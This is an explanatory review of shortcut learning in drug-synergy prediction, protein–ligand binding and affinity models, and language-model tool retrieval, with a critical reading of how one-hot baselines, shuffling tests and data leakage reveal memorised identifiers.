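Çandır and colleagues made one-hot substitution their main experiment. Using each model's published code, settings and training procedure, they trained the model once with its original features and once with one-hot codes for both drugs and cell lines. They also kept the original data and splits for four of the models. For the fifth, MatchMaker, they used a larger version of DrugComb, a database that combines many screening studies.

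| Model | Drug features | Drugs | Cell lines | Test examples | Result with one-hot codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSynergy | Fingerprints and other chemical properties | 38 | 39 | New pairs | Error 0.9% lower |
| MatchMaker | Chemical descriptors | 3,057 | 162 | New pairs | Error 3.1% higher |
| MARSY | Gene activity after treatment | 670 | 75 | New pairs | Error 6.4% lower |
| JointSyn | Molecular graphs and fingerprints | 38 | 34 | Random | Error within 0.6% |
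| DeepDDS | Molecular graphs | 36 | 31 | Random | AUC within 1.1% |

Error here means the average squared difference between predicted and measured scores. DeepDDS only classifies pairs as synergistic or antagonistic, so its measure is AUC, the probability that it ranks a random synergistic pair above a random antagonistic one. MARSY also predicts how cells respond to a single drug, and one-hot codes worked as well as the real features for that task too.

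For JointSyn and DeepDDS, the substitution changed the network as well as its input. Both models normally process a drug as a graph of atoms and bonds, which a one-hot code does not have, so Çandır and colleagues removed the graph components from the one-hot versions. However, the original developers had chosen their models' settings for real features. If that affected the comparison, it probably put the one-hot versions at a disadvantage, which makes their results more striking.

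### From new pairs to new drugs

Each example contains two drugs and a cell line, so a test example can be new in several ways. In the easiest test, only the exact combination of all three is new. Çandır and colleagues tested MatchMaker under four stricter conditions, each with ten splits of the data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured synergy, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

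| What is new in the test | DrugComb, real features | DrugComb, one-hot | NCI-ALMANAC, real features | NCI-ALMANAC, one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair of drugs | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| The cell line | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| At least one drug | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Both drugs | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

They added NCI-ALMANAC because DrugComb is very uneven. About two-thirds of DrugComb's drugs appear in only one or two combinations, while a few appear in more than ten thousand. In the filtered NCI-ALMANAC data, every drug appears in at least 4,000. Both datasets show the same pattern, so the imbalance probably doesn't cause it.

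The one-hot columns show how well a model can predict synergy without any description of the drugs. When one drug is new, the model can still use what it learned about the other drug and the cell line. When both are new, only the cell line appeared in training, and the correlation drops to about 0.1.

Real features have some advantage when a drug is new. On DrugComb with one new drug, the gap is 0.06, and the reported uncertainty on each figure is only 0.009. Çandır and colleagues write that the models bypass the true features, which is slightly too strong for this result. One-hot substitution shows that a model can reach a given score without chemical information, but a model trained on that information may still use it, and the shuffling result from Bertin and colleagues suggests that some of it is used.

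The advantage of real features is small, though, and depends on the metric. When both drugs in a DrugComb pair are absent from the training data, real features give a higher correlation than one-hot codes but also a higher error (237 compared with 224). This is probably because the one-hot model, having learned nothing about either drug, stays close to an average prediction, while the real-feature model makes more varied predictions that are often wrong.

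Part of the drop in the last row may also come from having less data. To keep test drugs out of training, Çandır and colleagues had to discard every pair that combined a training drug with a test drug, which removed about 68% of their examples.

Some recent models do less badly than others with new drugs. *SynCell* (2025), which adds a network of protein interactions specific to each cell line, reports its largest gains over earlier models when both drugs are new. The earlier models are so weak in that condition that even a large gain could leave the predictions fairly inaccurate.

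### Why one-hot codes do well on new cell lines

It seems odd that one-hot codes match gene expression on new cell lines, because the untrained code for a new cell line contains no usable information. The network has seen the two drugs, however, and often the same pair in other cell lines. The synergy of drugs *a* and *b* in cell line *c* can be written as

$$s(a,b,c) = m(a,b) + e(a,b,c)$$

where $m(a,b)$ is the pair's average across cell lines and $e(a,b,c)$ is how far this cell line departs from that average. If a pair scored 15, 20 and 25 in three training cell lines, 20 is a sensible guess for a fourth. A one-hot model can learn $m$ and make that guess. To do better, a model has to predict $e$ from gene expression, which means working out which pairs are unusually effective in this particular cell line. The near-identical correlations suggest that MatchMaker learned little or nothing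 of this kind.

Two other results support this explanation. On NCI-ALMANAC, the one-hot model does slightly better on new cell lines (0.57) than on new pairs (0.54), so results for the same pair in other cell lines are at least as useful as results for other pairs in the same cell line. Bertin and colleagues also tested their model on a breast cancer cell line absent from training, while allowing the same pairs to appear in other cell lines. R² was 0.382 with the original features and 0.373 with shuffled features. When they included that cell line in training but removed the test pairs from every cell line, R² was only 0.282.

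### What the models learn instead

A one-hot model might only memorise average scores. To check this, Çandır and colleagues built four simple predictors from averages of the training scores, taken over all the data, each drug pair, each cell line, or each cell line together with at least one of the drugs. The published models beat the best of these predictors by 38% to 141% in the easier tests, so they had learned more than any single average. In the harder tests, particularly those with new cell lines or two new drugs, some models did worse than the best predictor.

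Çandır and colleagues compare the task to filling gaps in a large table whose rows and columns are drugs, with a separate layer for each cell line. If drugs A and C have given similar results with the same partners, A's result with drug B is a good guide to C's result with B. A model can use this pattern without any information about the chemistry of A, B or C. Matrix factorisation fills in missing film ratings in the same way.

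Two further controls performed about as well as one-hot codes, or slightly worse. The first was shuffling, and the second replaced the drug features with vectors from MoLFormer, a model pretrained on text representations of molecules, while keeping one-hot codes for the cell lines. Richer chemical information therefore made no visible difference, at least in tests with familiar drugs.

A more demanding control looked for anything that the real features could add to a one-hot model. Çandır and colleagues trained a second model to predict the one-hot model's errors from the biological and chemical features, then added the two outputs:

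$$\hat{y}_{\text{final}} = \hat{y}_{\text{one-hot}} + \hat{y}_{\text{error}}$$

This partly addresses the redundancy problem, because the second model is scored only on what the identifiers did not predict. In most cases its predictions barely correlated with the actual errors. JointSyn was an exception, but its combined prediction was still no better.

In *SynVerse*, Tasnina, Haghani and Murali (2025) reached similar conclusions with sixteen models of their own. On new pairs the models had correlations between 0.78 and 0.94, but none was significantly better than a one-hot baseline, and shuffling the features made no significant difference. With only five runs per model, the comparison with the baseline could have missed small improvements. The baseline also came close to the published results of MARSY (0.81 compared with 0.84) and another recent model, SynergyX (0.88 compared with 0.91),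 on the same data.

Tasnina and colleagues then altered the training scores instead of the features. Within each cell line, they randomised which drugs were paired together but preserved each drug's total positive and negative synergy. Models trained on these false pairings kept 85% to 99% of their original correlation on real test data. When the randomisation did not preserve those totals, models kept only 20% to 65%. Much of what the models learned was therefore how synergistic each drug tends to be with any partner, similar to the popularity term $b_a$ in the ranking formula.

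The poor results of the simple averages are consistent with this, because none of the four averages combines a separate estimate for each drug, which is the information the randomised data preserved. A predictor that added the two drugs' typical scores would have been a stronger baseline.

How often a drug appeared in training was much less informative. Çandır and colleagues found that the training counts of the drugs and the cell line explained at most about 1% of the variation in MatchMaker's squared errors.

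### Synthetic data with repeated drugs

With real drugs, nobody knows exactly which features determine synergy. Çandır and colleagues therefore generated artificial drugs and cell lines for which they did know. In the simpler version, each drug and each cell line had 100 random features, of which only 20 affected the score:

$$y = w_d \cdot x_1 + w_d \cdot x_2 + 2\,w_c \cdot x_c + \varepsilon$$

The vectors $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_c$ hold the features of the two drugs and the cell line, $w_d$ and $w_c$ hold the weights, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. A weight of zero means that the feature is irrelevant.

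One dataset paired 50 drugs in every possible way and combined each pair with each of 50 cell lines, giving 61,250 examples that reused the same drugs and cell lines. The other had 24,500 examples, and no drug or cell line appeared twice. The researchers trained a linear model on each dataset and compared the 20 features with the largest learned weights with the 20 that mattered most. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

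Without repetition, the index was 1.00 in every condition, meaning that the model found all 20 features. With repetition and new drug pairs in the test, the index for drug features ranged from 0.43 (12 of 20 features correct) to 1.00, depending on how strongly the training penalised unnecessary weights. The predictions were nearly perfect in all these cases, even when some of the features the model found were wrong. When both test drugs were new, the index was between 0.33 and 0.43 and the errors were much larger.

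The second version used a neural network to generate the scores, so the features could interact. Each drug had 150 features, 50 of them relevant. Without repetition, the index for drug features was between 0.70 and 0.82 under the two stronger penalties, and just under 0.5 under the weakest. With repetition, it was between 0.16 and 0.33. Choosing 50 features at random would give about 0.20, so the network had hardly identified the relevant features.

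Çandır and colleagues conclude that models can learn from true features but that repetition makes them more likely to rely on shortcuts. The experiment supports the first claim well. It is less clear that repetition is the cause, because the datasets also differ in variety, with 49,000 different drugs in the one without repetition and 50 in the other.

In the simpler version, the linear model predicts scores for familiar drugs correctly if its weights give the right total for each of the 50 drugs. Many different sets of 100 weights meet those 50 conditions. More examples with the same 50 drugs would not remove this ambiguity, but more drugs would. Çandır and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training data and still recovered the features, but that smaller sample would have contained thousands of different drugs. A dataset with thousands of drugs that each appear many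 times would distinguish between the two explanations.

The distinction doesn't matter much for real screens, since laboratories usually test a small set of drugs in many combinations. But it does affect the remedy, because if the problem is too little variety, laboratories should add new drugs to their screens, even if they test each one less often.

### Ranking pairs within a tested panel

Despite these results, Çandır and colleagues consider the models useful for finding new synergistic pairs among drugs that a laboratory has already tested in other combinations. A panel of 100 drugs has 4,950 possible pairs, and a laboratory that has measured some of them can use a model to choose which to measure next. Because each drug has already been tested in some combination, the relevant test is the one with new pairs, and the model can legitimately learn from the drugs' identities. The same score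 would mislead a company that wanted to predict how a newly designed molecule would behave.

Bertin and colleagues had found that their model could not predict synergy for unfamiliar drugs, so they devoted an early round of experiments to pairs containing drugs they had not yet tested. After that, they let the model select pairs more freely. Over five rounds they tested about 5% of 2,916 possible pairs, and the average synergy of the selected pairs rose significantly. The model's predictions had no value in the first round and were only modestly accurate by the last, but that accuracy was enough to guide the search.

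## Predicting protein–ligand binding: how often an entity appears in the data

Much of what synergy models learn is how synergistic each drug tends to be overall. Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, found a similar problem in models that predict whether a drug binds to a protein. The predictions follow the pattern of links already recorded between drugs and proteins, not their chemistry, which the researchers called a *topological shortcut*. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found the same shortcut in newer models, and a related reliance on familiar molecules in models that predict how tightly a drug binds.

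### Binding data as a network

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body. A small molecule that does this is called a *ligand*. Researchers use the dissociation constant $K_d$ to describe how tightly a ligand binds. $K_d$ is the ligand concentration at which half of the protein molecules have a ligand attached, so a lower $K_d$ means tighter binding. To turn the measurements into a yes-or-no task, researchers label a protein–ligand pair as binding if its $K_d$ is below a chosen threshold.

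Chatterjee and colleagues examined DeepPurpose, a library of deep-learning models that take as input a ligand's structure, written as a string of characters, and a protein's amino acid sequence. The training data come from BindingDB, a public database of binding measurements. They form a network of 10,416 ligands and 1,391 proteins, in which a link labelled binding or non-binding connects each measured pair.

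The *degree ratio* of a ligand or protein *i* is the share of its links that are binding:

$$\rho_i = \frac{k_i^+}{k_i^+ + k_i^-}$$

Here $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ are the numbers of binding and non-binding links that entity $i$ has. The ligand Ripk1-IN-7 has one binding link and two non-binding links, so its degree ratio is 1/3. Few ligands have such a mix of binding and non-binding links.

| | Only binding links | Only non-binding links | Both kinds | Total |
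|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ligands | 3,084 | 6,539 | 793 | 10,416 |
| Proteins | 168 | 556 | 667 | 1,391 |

The ratio is exactly 0 or 1 for 92% of ligands and 52% of proteins. Although a ligand with a single measurement always has a ratio of 0 or 1, these figures still mean that an entity's past labels often predict its next one.

A few proteins and ligands, called hubs, have a very large number of links. Chatterjee and colleagues found that proteins and ligands with more links tend to have a lower average $K_d$ (rank correlations of −0.47 for proteins and −0.29 for ligands). Hubs also have less varied $K_d$ values, so most of their links fall on the binding side of the threshold. This is probably because researchers repeatedly test proteins known to bind drug-like molecules and variants of ligands that already work. Because hubs account for most of the links, a model that has learned that they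 usually bind gets most of the test right.

### A baseline that uses only link counts

DeepPurpose's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the proteins' degree ratios. Even a perfect model would show some correlation, because it would give higher predictions, on average, to proteins that bind more of their tested ligands. The errors are stronger evidence of shortcut learning, since the most confident false positives involved proteins with high degree ratios and the false negatives involved proteins with low ones.

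For a direct comparison, Chatterjee and colleagues built a *configuration model*, which has no access to structures or sequences. It considers all networks in which each ligand and protein keeps, on average, its own numbers of binding and non-binding links, and assumes that the links are otherwise as random as possible. The probability $p_{ij}$ that a measured link between ligand *i* and protein *j* is a binding one then follows from the paper's equations. Their normalising terms cancel, which leaves

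$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_i + \beta_j$$

where $\alpha_i$ is one number for the ligand and $\beta_j$ is one number for the protein, both fitted to the link counts. No term depends on the particular pair. This is the popularity term $b_a$ from the ranking formula, once for each partner, without even the memorised associations that a one-hot model can learn.

In the ordinary test, the configuration model and the best DeepPurpose model both had an AUROC of 0.86. AUROC is another name for AUC, the ranking measure from the previous section, and chance level is 0.5. On AUPRC, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, DeepPurpose scored 0.64 and the configuration model 0.61. Each AUPRC score has an error bar of 0.009, so DeepPurpose's small advantage is probably real.

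Chatterjee and colleagues then divided the test by what was new. The table gives AUROC.

| What is new in the test | DeepPurpose | Configuration model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pair | 0.82 ± 0.004 | 0.83 ± 0.011 |
| The protein | 0.76 ± 0.041 | 0.77 ± 0.055 |
| Both the protein and the ligand | 0.61 ± 0.074 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |

When only the protein is new, the configuration model uses the ligand's degree ratio as its prediction and matches DeepPurpose. When the ligand is also new, the model has no counts to use and gives every pair the same probability, so it necessarily scores 0.50.

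The remaining 0.11 suggests that DeepPurpose learned something from structures and sequences. If the error bar of 0.074 is the standard deviation over the five folds, the standard error is about 0.033 and DeepPurpose is roughly three standard errors above chance, but the true uncertainty is larger because the folds share training data. What the model learned may also be a weaker form of the same shortcut. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) points out that a model can estimate a new protein's degree ratio from training proteins with similar sequences.

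### Shuffling structures and sequences

Chatterjee and colleagues also randomly reassigned the structures among the ligands and the sequences among the proteins, while each entity kept its own labels. AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, and AUPRC from 0.64 to 0.62. A reassigned sequence still identifies its protein if the training and test data use the same reassignment, as they presumably did here.

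They describe the result as no change and conclude that DeepPurpose does not use the features. But the drop of 0.02 is several times the size of the error bars, so correct chemistry probably helps a little. The experiment also used the ordinary test, in which most proteins and ligands also appear in the training data. In drug synergy prediction, shuffling the features lowered scores most when a drug was absent from the training data. Repeating the shuffling experiment on unseen proteins and ligands would have shown whether the 0.11 above chance depends on real chemistry.

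A more elaborate representation of the molecules did not solve the problem. MolTrans, which breaks ligands and proteins into common fragments, scored 0.952 when only the protein–ligand pair was new, but 0.572 (± 0.104) when the protein and the ligand were both new.

### AI-Bind: balanced negatives and pretrained features

Chatterjee and colleagues proposed a two-part fix called AI-Bind. To give every entity both kinds of label, it adds unmeasured pairs that probably do not bind, judging by their distance in the network. If ligand A binds protein P, ligand B also binds P, and B binds protein Q, then A and Q are three steps apart. Measured binding gets weaker with distance, and beyond seven steps the average is too weak to count as binding, so AI-Bind uses pairs seven steps apart as non-binding examples. It then removes entities that still have only one kind of label.

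The other part replaces features learned from the binding data with features learned from much larger collections of 19.9 million compounds and 546,790 proteins without binding labels. A simple network called VecNet combines the compound and protein features. The table shows the results on the rebalanced data when both the compound and the protein are new.

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
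| VecNet (AI-Bind) | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| DeepPurpose | 0.646 | 0.576 |
| MolTrans | 0.612 | 0.478 |
| Configuration model | 0.500 | 0.464 |

Rebalancing seems to account for the smaller part of the improvement. DeepPurpose scored 0.61 before rebalancing and 0.646 after it, which is within the error bar of the first score. VecNet scored another 0.10 higher, but its network and features both differ from DeepPurpose's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The paper's discussion reports improvements over DeepPurpose of 24% in AUROC and 74% in AUPRC, but on the shared data in the table they are 16% and 25%.

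The test may also be easier than a real search for drugs. Some of its non-binding pairs come from measurements, but others are at least eleven steps apart in the network, and a model might recognise those from the broad families of the ligand and protein. Ahmadian and colleagues add that it is not well understood why AI-Bind is robust.

Chatterjee and colleagues also ran docking simulations, which estimate how well a ligand fits a protein's three-dimensional shape, on proteins involved in COVID-19. The simulations agreed with 74 of AI-Bind's 84 top predictions. However, the researchers counted any binding energy below −1.75 kcal/mol as binding. That corresponds to a $K_d$ of roughly 50 millimolar, about fifty times weaker than the paper's threshold for labelling a measured pair non-binding. The median energies separate the top predictions (−7.65 kcal/mol) from the bottom ones (−3.0 kcal/mol)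 more convincingly.

### The same shortcut in newer models

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TAPB*, tested whether two deep-learning models, DrugBAN and TransformerCPI, rely on the drug or the protein by replacing one of them with random numbers. The models were trained on the BindingDB and BioSNAP datasets. A model that needs both partners should then fail to distinguish binding from non-binding pairs. Both models still grouped many of the binding pairs together when the protein was real and the drug was random, but binding pairs from BindingDB were scattered almost at random when only the drug was real.

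This was surprising because earlier work had attributed the shortcut to the drugs. A 2026 review, *How Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technologies Shape Drug–Drug and Drug–Target Interaction Modeling*, describes a test that TransformerCPI's developers designed to guard against memorised ligands, in which the same drug has to bind one protein and not another. In Lin and colleagues' BindingDB split, the drugs' labels were nearly balanced, but for most proteins almost all the labels were of one kind. The bias was reversed in the Human dataset, so whether the drug or the protein provides the shortcut depends on how researchers assembled the data.

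Lin and colleagues then tested the cause by changing the training data. In one training set, each drug had only one kind of label and each protein had both, and DrugBAN relied on the drug instead. In another, every drug and every protein had one binding and one non-binding pair, and DrugBAN relied on neither. The model and its settings stayed the same, so this is better evidence of a cause than the 0.94 correlation. However, the conclusions rest on inspecting two-dimensional plots of the models' internal features, which is less precise than comparing scores.

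Their own model, TAPB, randomly deletes 70% of each protein's sequence features during training, which makes the protein harder to memorise, and adds a statistical correction for the proteins' label histories. On BindingDB pairs with no drugs or proteins from training, its AUROC was 0.676, which was higher than DrugBAN's but far below the scores that models reach on proteins seen in training.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the recent model MIDTI against baselines that use only degree ratios. On an ordinary test, a baseline that used only the protein's ratio, and no information about the drug, performed about as well as the sophisticated models. The dataset contains no measured non-binding pairs, so the researchers treated every unrecorded pair as non-binding. As a result, the degree ratio largely reflects how many partners researchers have found for an entity so far.

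They also built *entity-balanced* tests, in which each drug and each protein has about as many binding as non-binding pairs. A model that has learned only that a certain drug usually binds will be wrong on about half of that drug's pairs. The degree-ratio baselines fell almost to chance, and MIDTI's score dropped sharply towards theirs. The result was similar for five datasets that record which bacteria a virus can infect. The drop was smaller for drug synergy because the labels were already more balanced.

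Unlike unseen-entity splits, entity-balanced tests can evaluate models that predict from an entity's position in the network, which cannot handle an entity without links. They also keep more of the data than splits in which every entity is new, especially when each example has three entities. But models can still use memorised associations in entity-balanced tests, such as which class of ligands a particular protein binds, as they can in the balanced test sets for rankers.

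A high degree ratio can also be accurate information. Ahmadian and colleagues note that some proteins do bind many different molecules, and they recommend using entity-balanced tests alongside ordinary ones, not in place of them. The review *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (2026) makes a similar point about the number of links, noting that proteins such as p53 have many partly because they are central to cell survival.

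### Familiar molecules in affinity benchmarks

Other models predict how tightly a ligand binds instead of whether it binds. Researchers usually train them on PDBbind, a database of three-dimensional structures of proteins with ligands attached, and test them on the CASF-2016 benchmark, which has 285 such structures. No test structure is in the training data, but according to *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* (2023), all of the test proteins and a third of the test ligands appear there in other structures.

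Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, found that 49% of CASF structures had a very close match in the training data, with a similar protein, ligand, position and binding strength. They removed these matches from the training data, along with near-duplicates within it, to create a version called CleanSplit. The table shows the typical error on CASF-2016 after training on each version. An error of 1 means the predicted binding constant is wrong by a factor of ten.

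| Method | Original PDBbind | CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar training ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |

GEMS is Graber and colleagues' own model, and Pafnucy is a well-known model from 2018. Pafnucy is clearly better than GEMS on the original data but clearly worse on the cleaned data, so the leak changed both the models' ranking and the size of the errors.

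GEMS without the protein is a ligand-only ablation. Graber and colleagues argue that its large error on CleanSplit shows that the full model understands how proteins and ligands interact. The results only partly support this. Removing the protein increases the error by 0.20 on the original data and by 0.26 on CleanSplit, so the protein matters somewhat more after cleaning, but much of the prediction can still be made from the ligand alone. Some of that may be legitimate chemistry, because general properties of a ligand, such as its size, can affect how tightly it binds to many proteins. The ablation cannot distinguish the use of those properties from memorisation of particular ligands.

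Results on stricter splits also cast doubt on pretrained features as a general fix. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, divided the database so that the test proteins and ligands do not closely resemble those in training. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HonestAffinity*, used this split to test protein features from ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. The features raised the correlation between predicted and measured affinity from 0.529 to 0.548 on the validation data, but lowered it from 0.497 to 0.433 on the strictest test. Scores vary considerably between training runs, but the features also hurt performance on all three strict tests in a resampling check.

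Pretrained features seemed to help AI-Bind with unseen proteins. This may be because AI-Bind identifies proteins by their exact sequences, so a close relative of a training protein can count as unseen. Pretrained features give related proteins similar representations, which should help most when the training data include relatives. Wei and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. The explanation also fits CleanSplit, where language-model features improved GEMS, because that filter leaves many familiar proteins in the training data. The studies also differ in their networks and data, so this remains a hypothesis.

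### Boltz-2 and models without structures

*Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most widely used affinity models. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein and ligand together, and then how tightly they bind. In *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)*, Adury, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) tested it on proteins whose binding sites they had altered. One version replaced the amino acids around the site with small ones that cannot hold the ligand, another replaced them with bulky ones that block the space, and a third reversed the site's electrical properties. With these changes, known binders should no longer rank above non-binders.

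The score is the share of binders in the top 30% of the ranking divided by the share in the whole set. A random order gives 1, and the maximum is about 3.3. For JAK2, a protein involved in inflammation, Boltz-2 scored about 3.2 with the normal site and 1.5 to 2.5 with the altered ones. For a receptor involved in pain, it scored 2.0 to 2.5 with the normal site and 1.3 to 2.0 with the altered ones.

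Adury and colleagues conclude that Boltz-2 scores the ligand regardless of the protein, but the drop from 3.2 suggests that the binding site has some influence. An altered JAK2 also keeps most of its sequence, so Boltz-2 could still identify the protein from that sequence and give higher scores to ligands that resemble its known binders. Testing the same ligands on an unrelated protein would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, much of the ranking does not depend on a working binding site. Boltz-2 also did best on targets whose binders resembled molecules in its training data, although the comparison covers only four proteins.

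Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026) built STORM, a model that uses no structural information. It represents a protein with a code computed from its database ID, together with its species and standard annotations of its family and function. On a benchmark of 15,304 recent measurements, STORM's predictions had a correlation of 0.355 with the measured values, compared with 0.303 for Boltz-2. The two models performed about equally on three smaller benchmarks.

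These correlations compare ligands within the same experiment, which normally involves a single protein. A protein's general tendency to bind shifts all of those predictions together, so it cannot improve the score, but a ligand's general tendency to bind can. When Pandit and colleagues combined 15 copies of a model that received no protein information, the correlation was 0.256 on the large benchmark, 73% of the full STORM model's score. On OpenFE, a benchmark whose proteins were absent from STORM's training data, the ligand-only models reached 87% of STORM's score. Part of STORM's advantage comes from its greater variety of ligand descriptions. In a more closely matched comparison, the protein inputs added 0.062 to the correlation on the large benchmark and 0.046 on OpenFE.

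## Choosing tools: names, descriptions and tools never seen before

Language models also have to handle unfamiliar entities when they use tools. A tool is software that the model can call, such as a weather service. The model usually receives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and its parameters, which are the values a call has to include. A weather tool might have the name get_weather, the description "Returns current conditions", and one parameter for the city.

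If there are only a few tools, the model can read the whole list and pick one, a step called *tool selection*. If there are thousands, a separate program called a *retriever* first narrows them to a handful (*tool retrieval*), usually by turning the request and each description into vectors and comparing them. A new tool comes with a description but no history, so both steps should work for tools absent from training.

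### A retriever that fails outside its own benchmark

ToolBench is a large collection of web tools, with requests that a language model wrote from the tools' descriptions. Its developers released a retriever trained on it. *STUN-Bench* (Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta, 2026) tested this retriever on two sets of tools, measuring how often the first five results included at least one right tool (Hit@5). On STUN-Bench, which has 309 requests for 172 ToolBench tools, the retriever scored 0.974 from descriptions alone. On an independent pool of 5,140 tools from other benchmarks, it scored 0.005, where five random tools would score 0.001.

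The released retriever had trained on 87,322 of the 87,419 requests in ToolBench's single-tool collection, which has labelled requests for all 172 of these tools. Its 0.974 is therefore not a result on unfamiliar tools, although ToolBench calls them "unseen" and STUN-Bench describes them as held out. The retriever probably also saw many of the test requests, because ToolBench's published procedure filters out only one list of them and leaves exact copies of 314 of the 765 in the data.

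The table compares Hit@5 for this retriever with word matching and with three versions of BGE, a general-purpose text retriever.

| Retriever | ToolBench training | STUN-Bench | Independent pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released with ToolBench | Includes the test tools | 0.974 | 0.005 |
| BGE, full training | Includes the test tools | 0.962 | 0.218 |
| BGE, clean training | Excludes the test tools | 0.878 | 0.219 |
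| BGE as released | None | 0.764 | 0.181 |
| Word matching (BM25) | None | 0.689 | 0.136 |

Chakraborty and colleagues write that they cannot say whether the retriever fails because of memorisation or because the independent pool contains a different kind of data. The pool is hard for every retriever, but most score more than a hundred times chance. BGE's full training included the same tools and test requests as the ToolBench retriever's, and it did as well on the independent pool as the clean version. Training on the test tools therefore does not by itself make a retriever fail on other tools. The starting model may matter more. The ToolBench retriever began as BERT, a general language model that had to learn retrieval from ToolBench, whereas BGE could already compare texts.

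The ToolBench retriever's failure is specific to matching requests with unfamiliar descriptions, and it can still match requests with each other. When the independent pool also included past requests for some of its tools, the retriever found the right tool for 43.7% of new requests for those tools, not far below the 48% to 53% for Jina, a general-purpose retriever.

To measure the effect of familiarity more directly, Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the ToolBench retriever without any examples for the test tools. Hit@5 fell from 0.696 to 0.330 on one group of these tools and from 0.777 to 0.307 on the other. Hit@5 did not fall for tools that stayed in the training data, or when they removed a similar number of examples at random. However, the removed examples probably included copies of the test requests, so the comparison does not separate the effect of familiar tools from that of leaked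 questions. The retrained versions also score far below the released one, and the researchers could not find out why.

Even so, 0.330 is much higher than 0.005. The test tools were new to the retrained version, but they came from the same catalogue as its training tools and had descriptions in the same style. If the released retriever behaves similarly, unfamiliar tools explain only part of its drop in score, and the change of catalogue probably explains much of the rest.

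A comparison with BGE better separates the effect of seeing the tools in training from the effect of leaked questions. Chakraborty and colleagues removed exact and near copies of the test requests from the training data, then trained one version of BGE with the test tools and one without, using equal amounts of data. The version trained with the test tools scored 0.929 and the other 0.873, a difference of 5.6 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.2). The difference disappears on the independent pool, where the two versions scored 0.224 and 0.219. Seeing the tools in training therefore raises the score even when the questions are new, as one would expect from an identifier shortcut, though the gain is modest for a retriever that can already compare texts.

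### Choosing without reading a description

A simpler model shows how well memorised associations alone can predict which tool is used. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted a classifier to 25,000 past requests, each labelled with the tool that handled it. The classifier predicts a tool from the words in a request. It doesn't use tool descriptions, so it lacks the matching term in the ranking formula from the first section.

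The classifier chose a right tool for 81.7% of 729 test requests, even after exact and near copies were removed from its training data. The best method that used a language model scored 58.7%, and a language model that chose among five tools found from their descriptions scored 52.8%. The classifier also outperformed them on the two groups of tools that ToolBench calls unseen, because the past requests covered those tools too. In the STUN-Bench split, the past requests don't cover the held-out tools, and the classifier scores zero on them because it cannot output a tool that was never a label.

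The 81.7% is probably higher than it would be with real users. Each request was written from a tool's description, so requests for the same tool share much of the description's vocabulary, and the classifier can learn that wording from the requests.

Past requests also help identify the right tool on MetaTool, a benchmark on which a model chooses among ten similar tools. *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents each tool by the average vector of three other requests for it, and assigns each new request to the tool with the closest average. This method chose the right tool 75% of the time, while three language models that read the list of tools did so 57%, 72% and 75% of the time.

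### How shared experience hides new tools

Past requests can also help a retriever without any training, if several organisations pool records of which tool handled which request and add them to the index that the retriever searches. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated this with five organisations. When the pool contained past requests for every test tool, adding it raised the accuracy of the final choice from 52.8% to 58.7%. When the pool had none for the 172 held-out tools, overall accuracy fell to 42.2%, and accuracy on the held-out tools fell from 53.4% to 27.8%. Testing only on tools with past requests would therefore have made the method look beneficial, even though it makes new tools much harder to find.

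One of the same researchers examined the cause in *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval* (Chakraborty, 2026). According to the paper, a tool's rank depends on its best-matching entry in the index, so every past request gives a used tool another chance to match, while an unused tool has only its documentation. On StableToolBench, the cleaned-up version of ToolBench on which STUN-Bench is based, adding past requests lowered Hit@5 from 0.733 to 0.400 for the held-out tools and raised it from 0.658 to 0.801 for the others.

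Chakraborty then tried a form of shuffling, replacing each past request with text of the same length, mostly from requests for other tools. Hit@5 for the held-out tools hardly changed (0.422), so even irrelevant requests attached to other tools push them down the ranking. For the other tools it fell from 0.801 to 0.474, so their gain depended on having the right text. In the drug-synergy experiments, shuffled features did almost no harm on familiar drugs because the models could learn them as labels. That was not possible here because no model trained on the shuffled text.

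To protect new tools, Chakraborty proposed a rule called ZoE that scores documentation and past requests separately. For a tool with past requests, it calculates

$$\text{score} = (1-w)D + wR$$

$D$ measures how similar the new request is to the tool's documentation, and $R$ how similar it is to the closest past request for that tool. ZoE puts both on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The weight $w$ sets how much past requests count. A tool with no past requests scores $D$ alone, and a tool with a closely matching past request can rank above it. On StableToolBench, Hit@5 for held-out tools was 0.785 with ZoE and 0.683 with a router that reserved one of the five places for a match from past requests.

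### Names as labels and names as descriptions

A tool's name can be an identifier, content or both. A name like tool_07 doesn't describe the tool, so a model can connect it with weather requests only by remembering earlier examples or reading the description. The name get_weather is an accurate description that a model can understand on first sight. But a model trained on thousands of calls to get_weather may also have memorised that exact string as the usual answer to certain requests.

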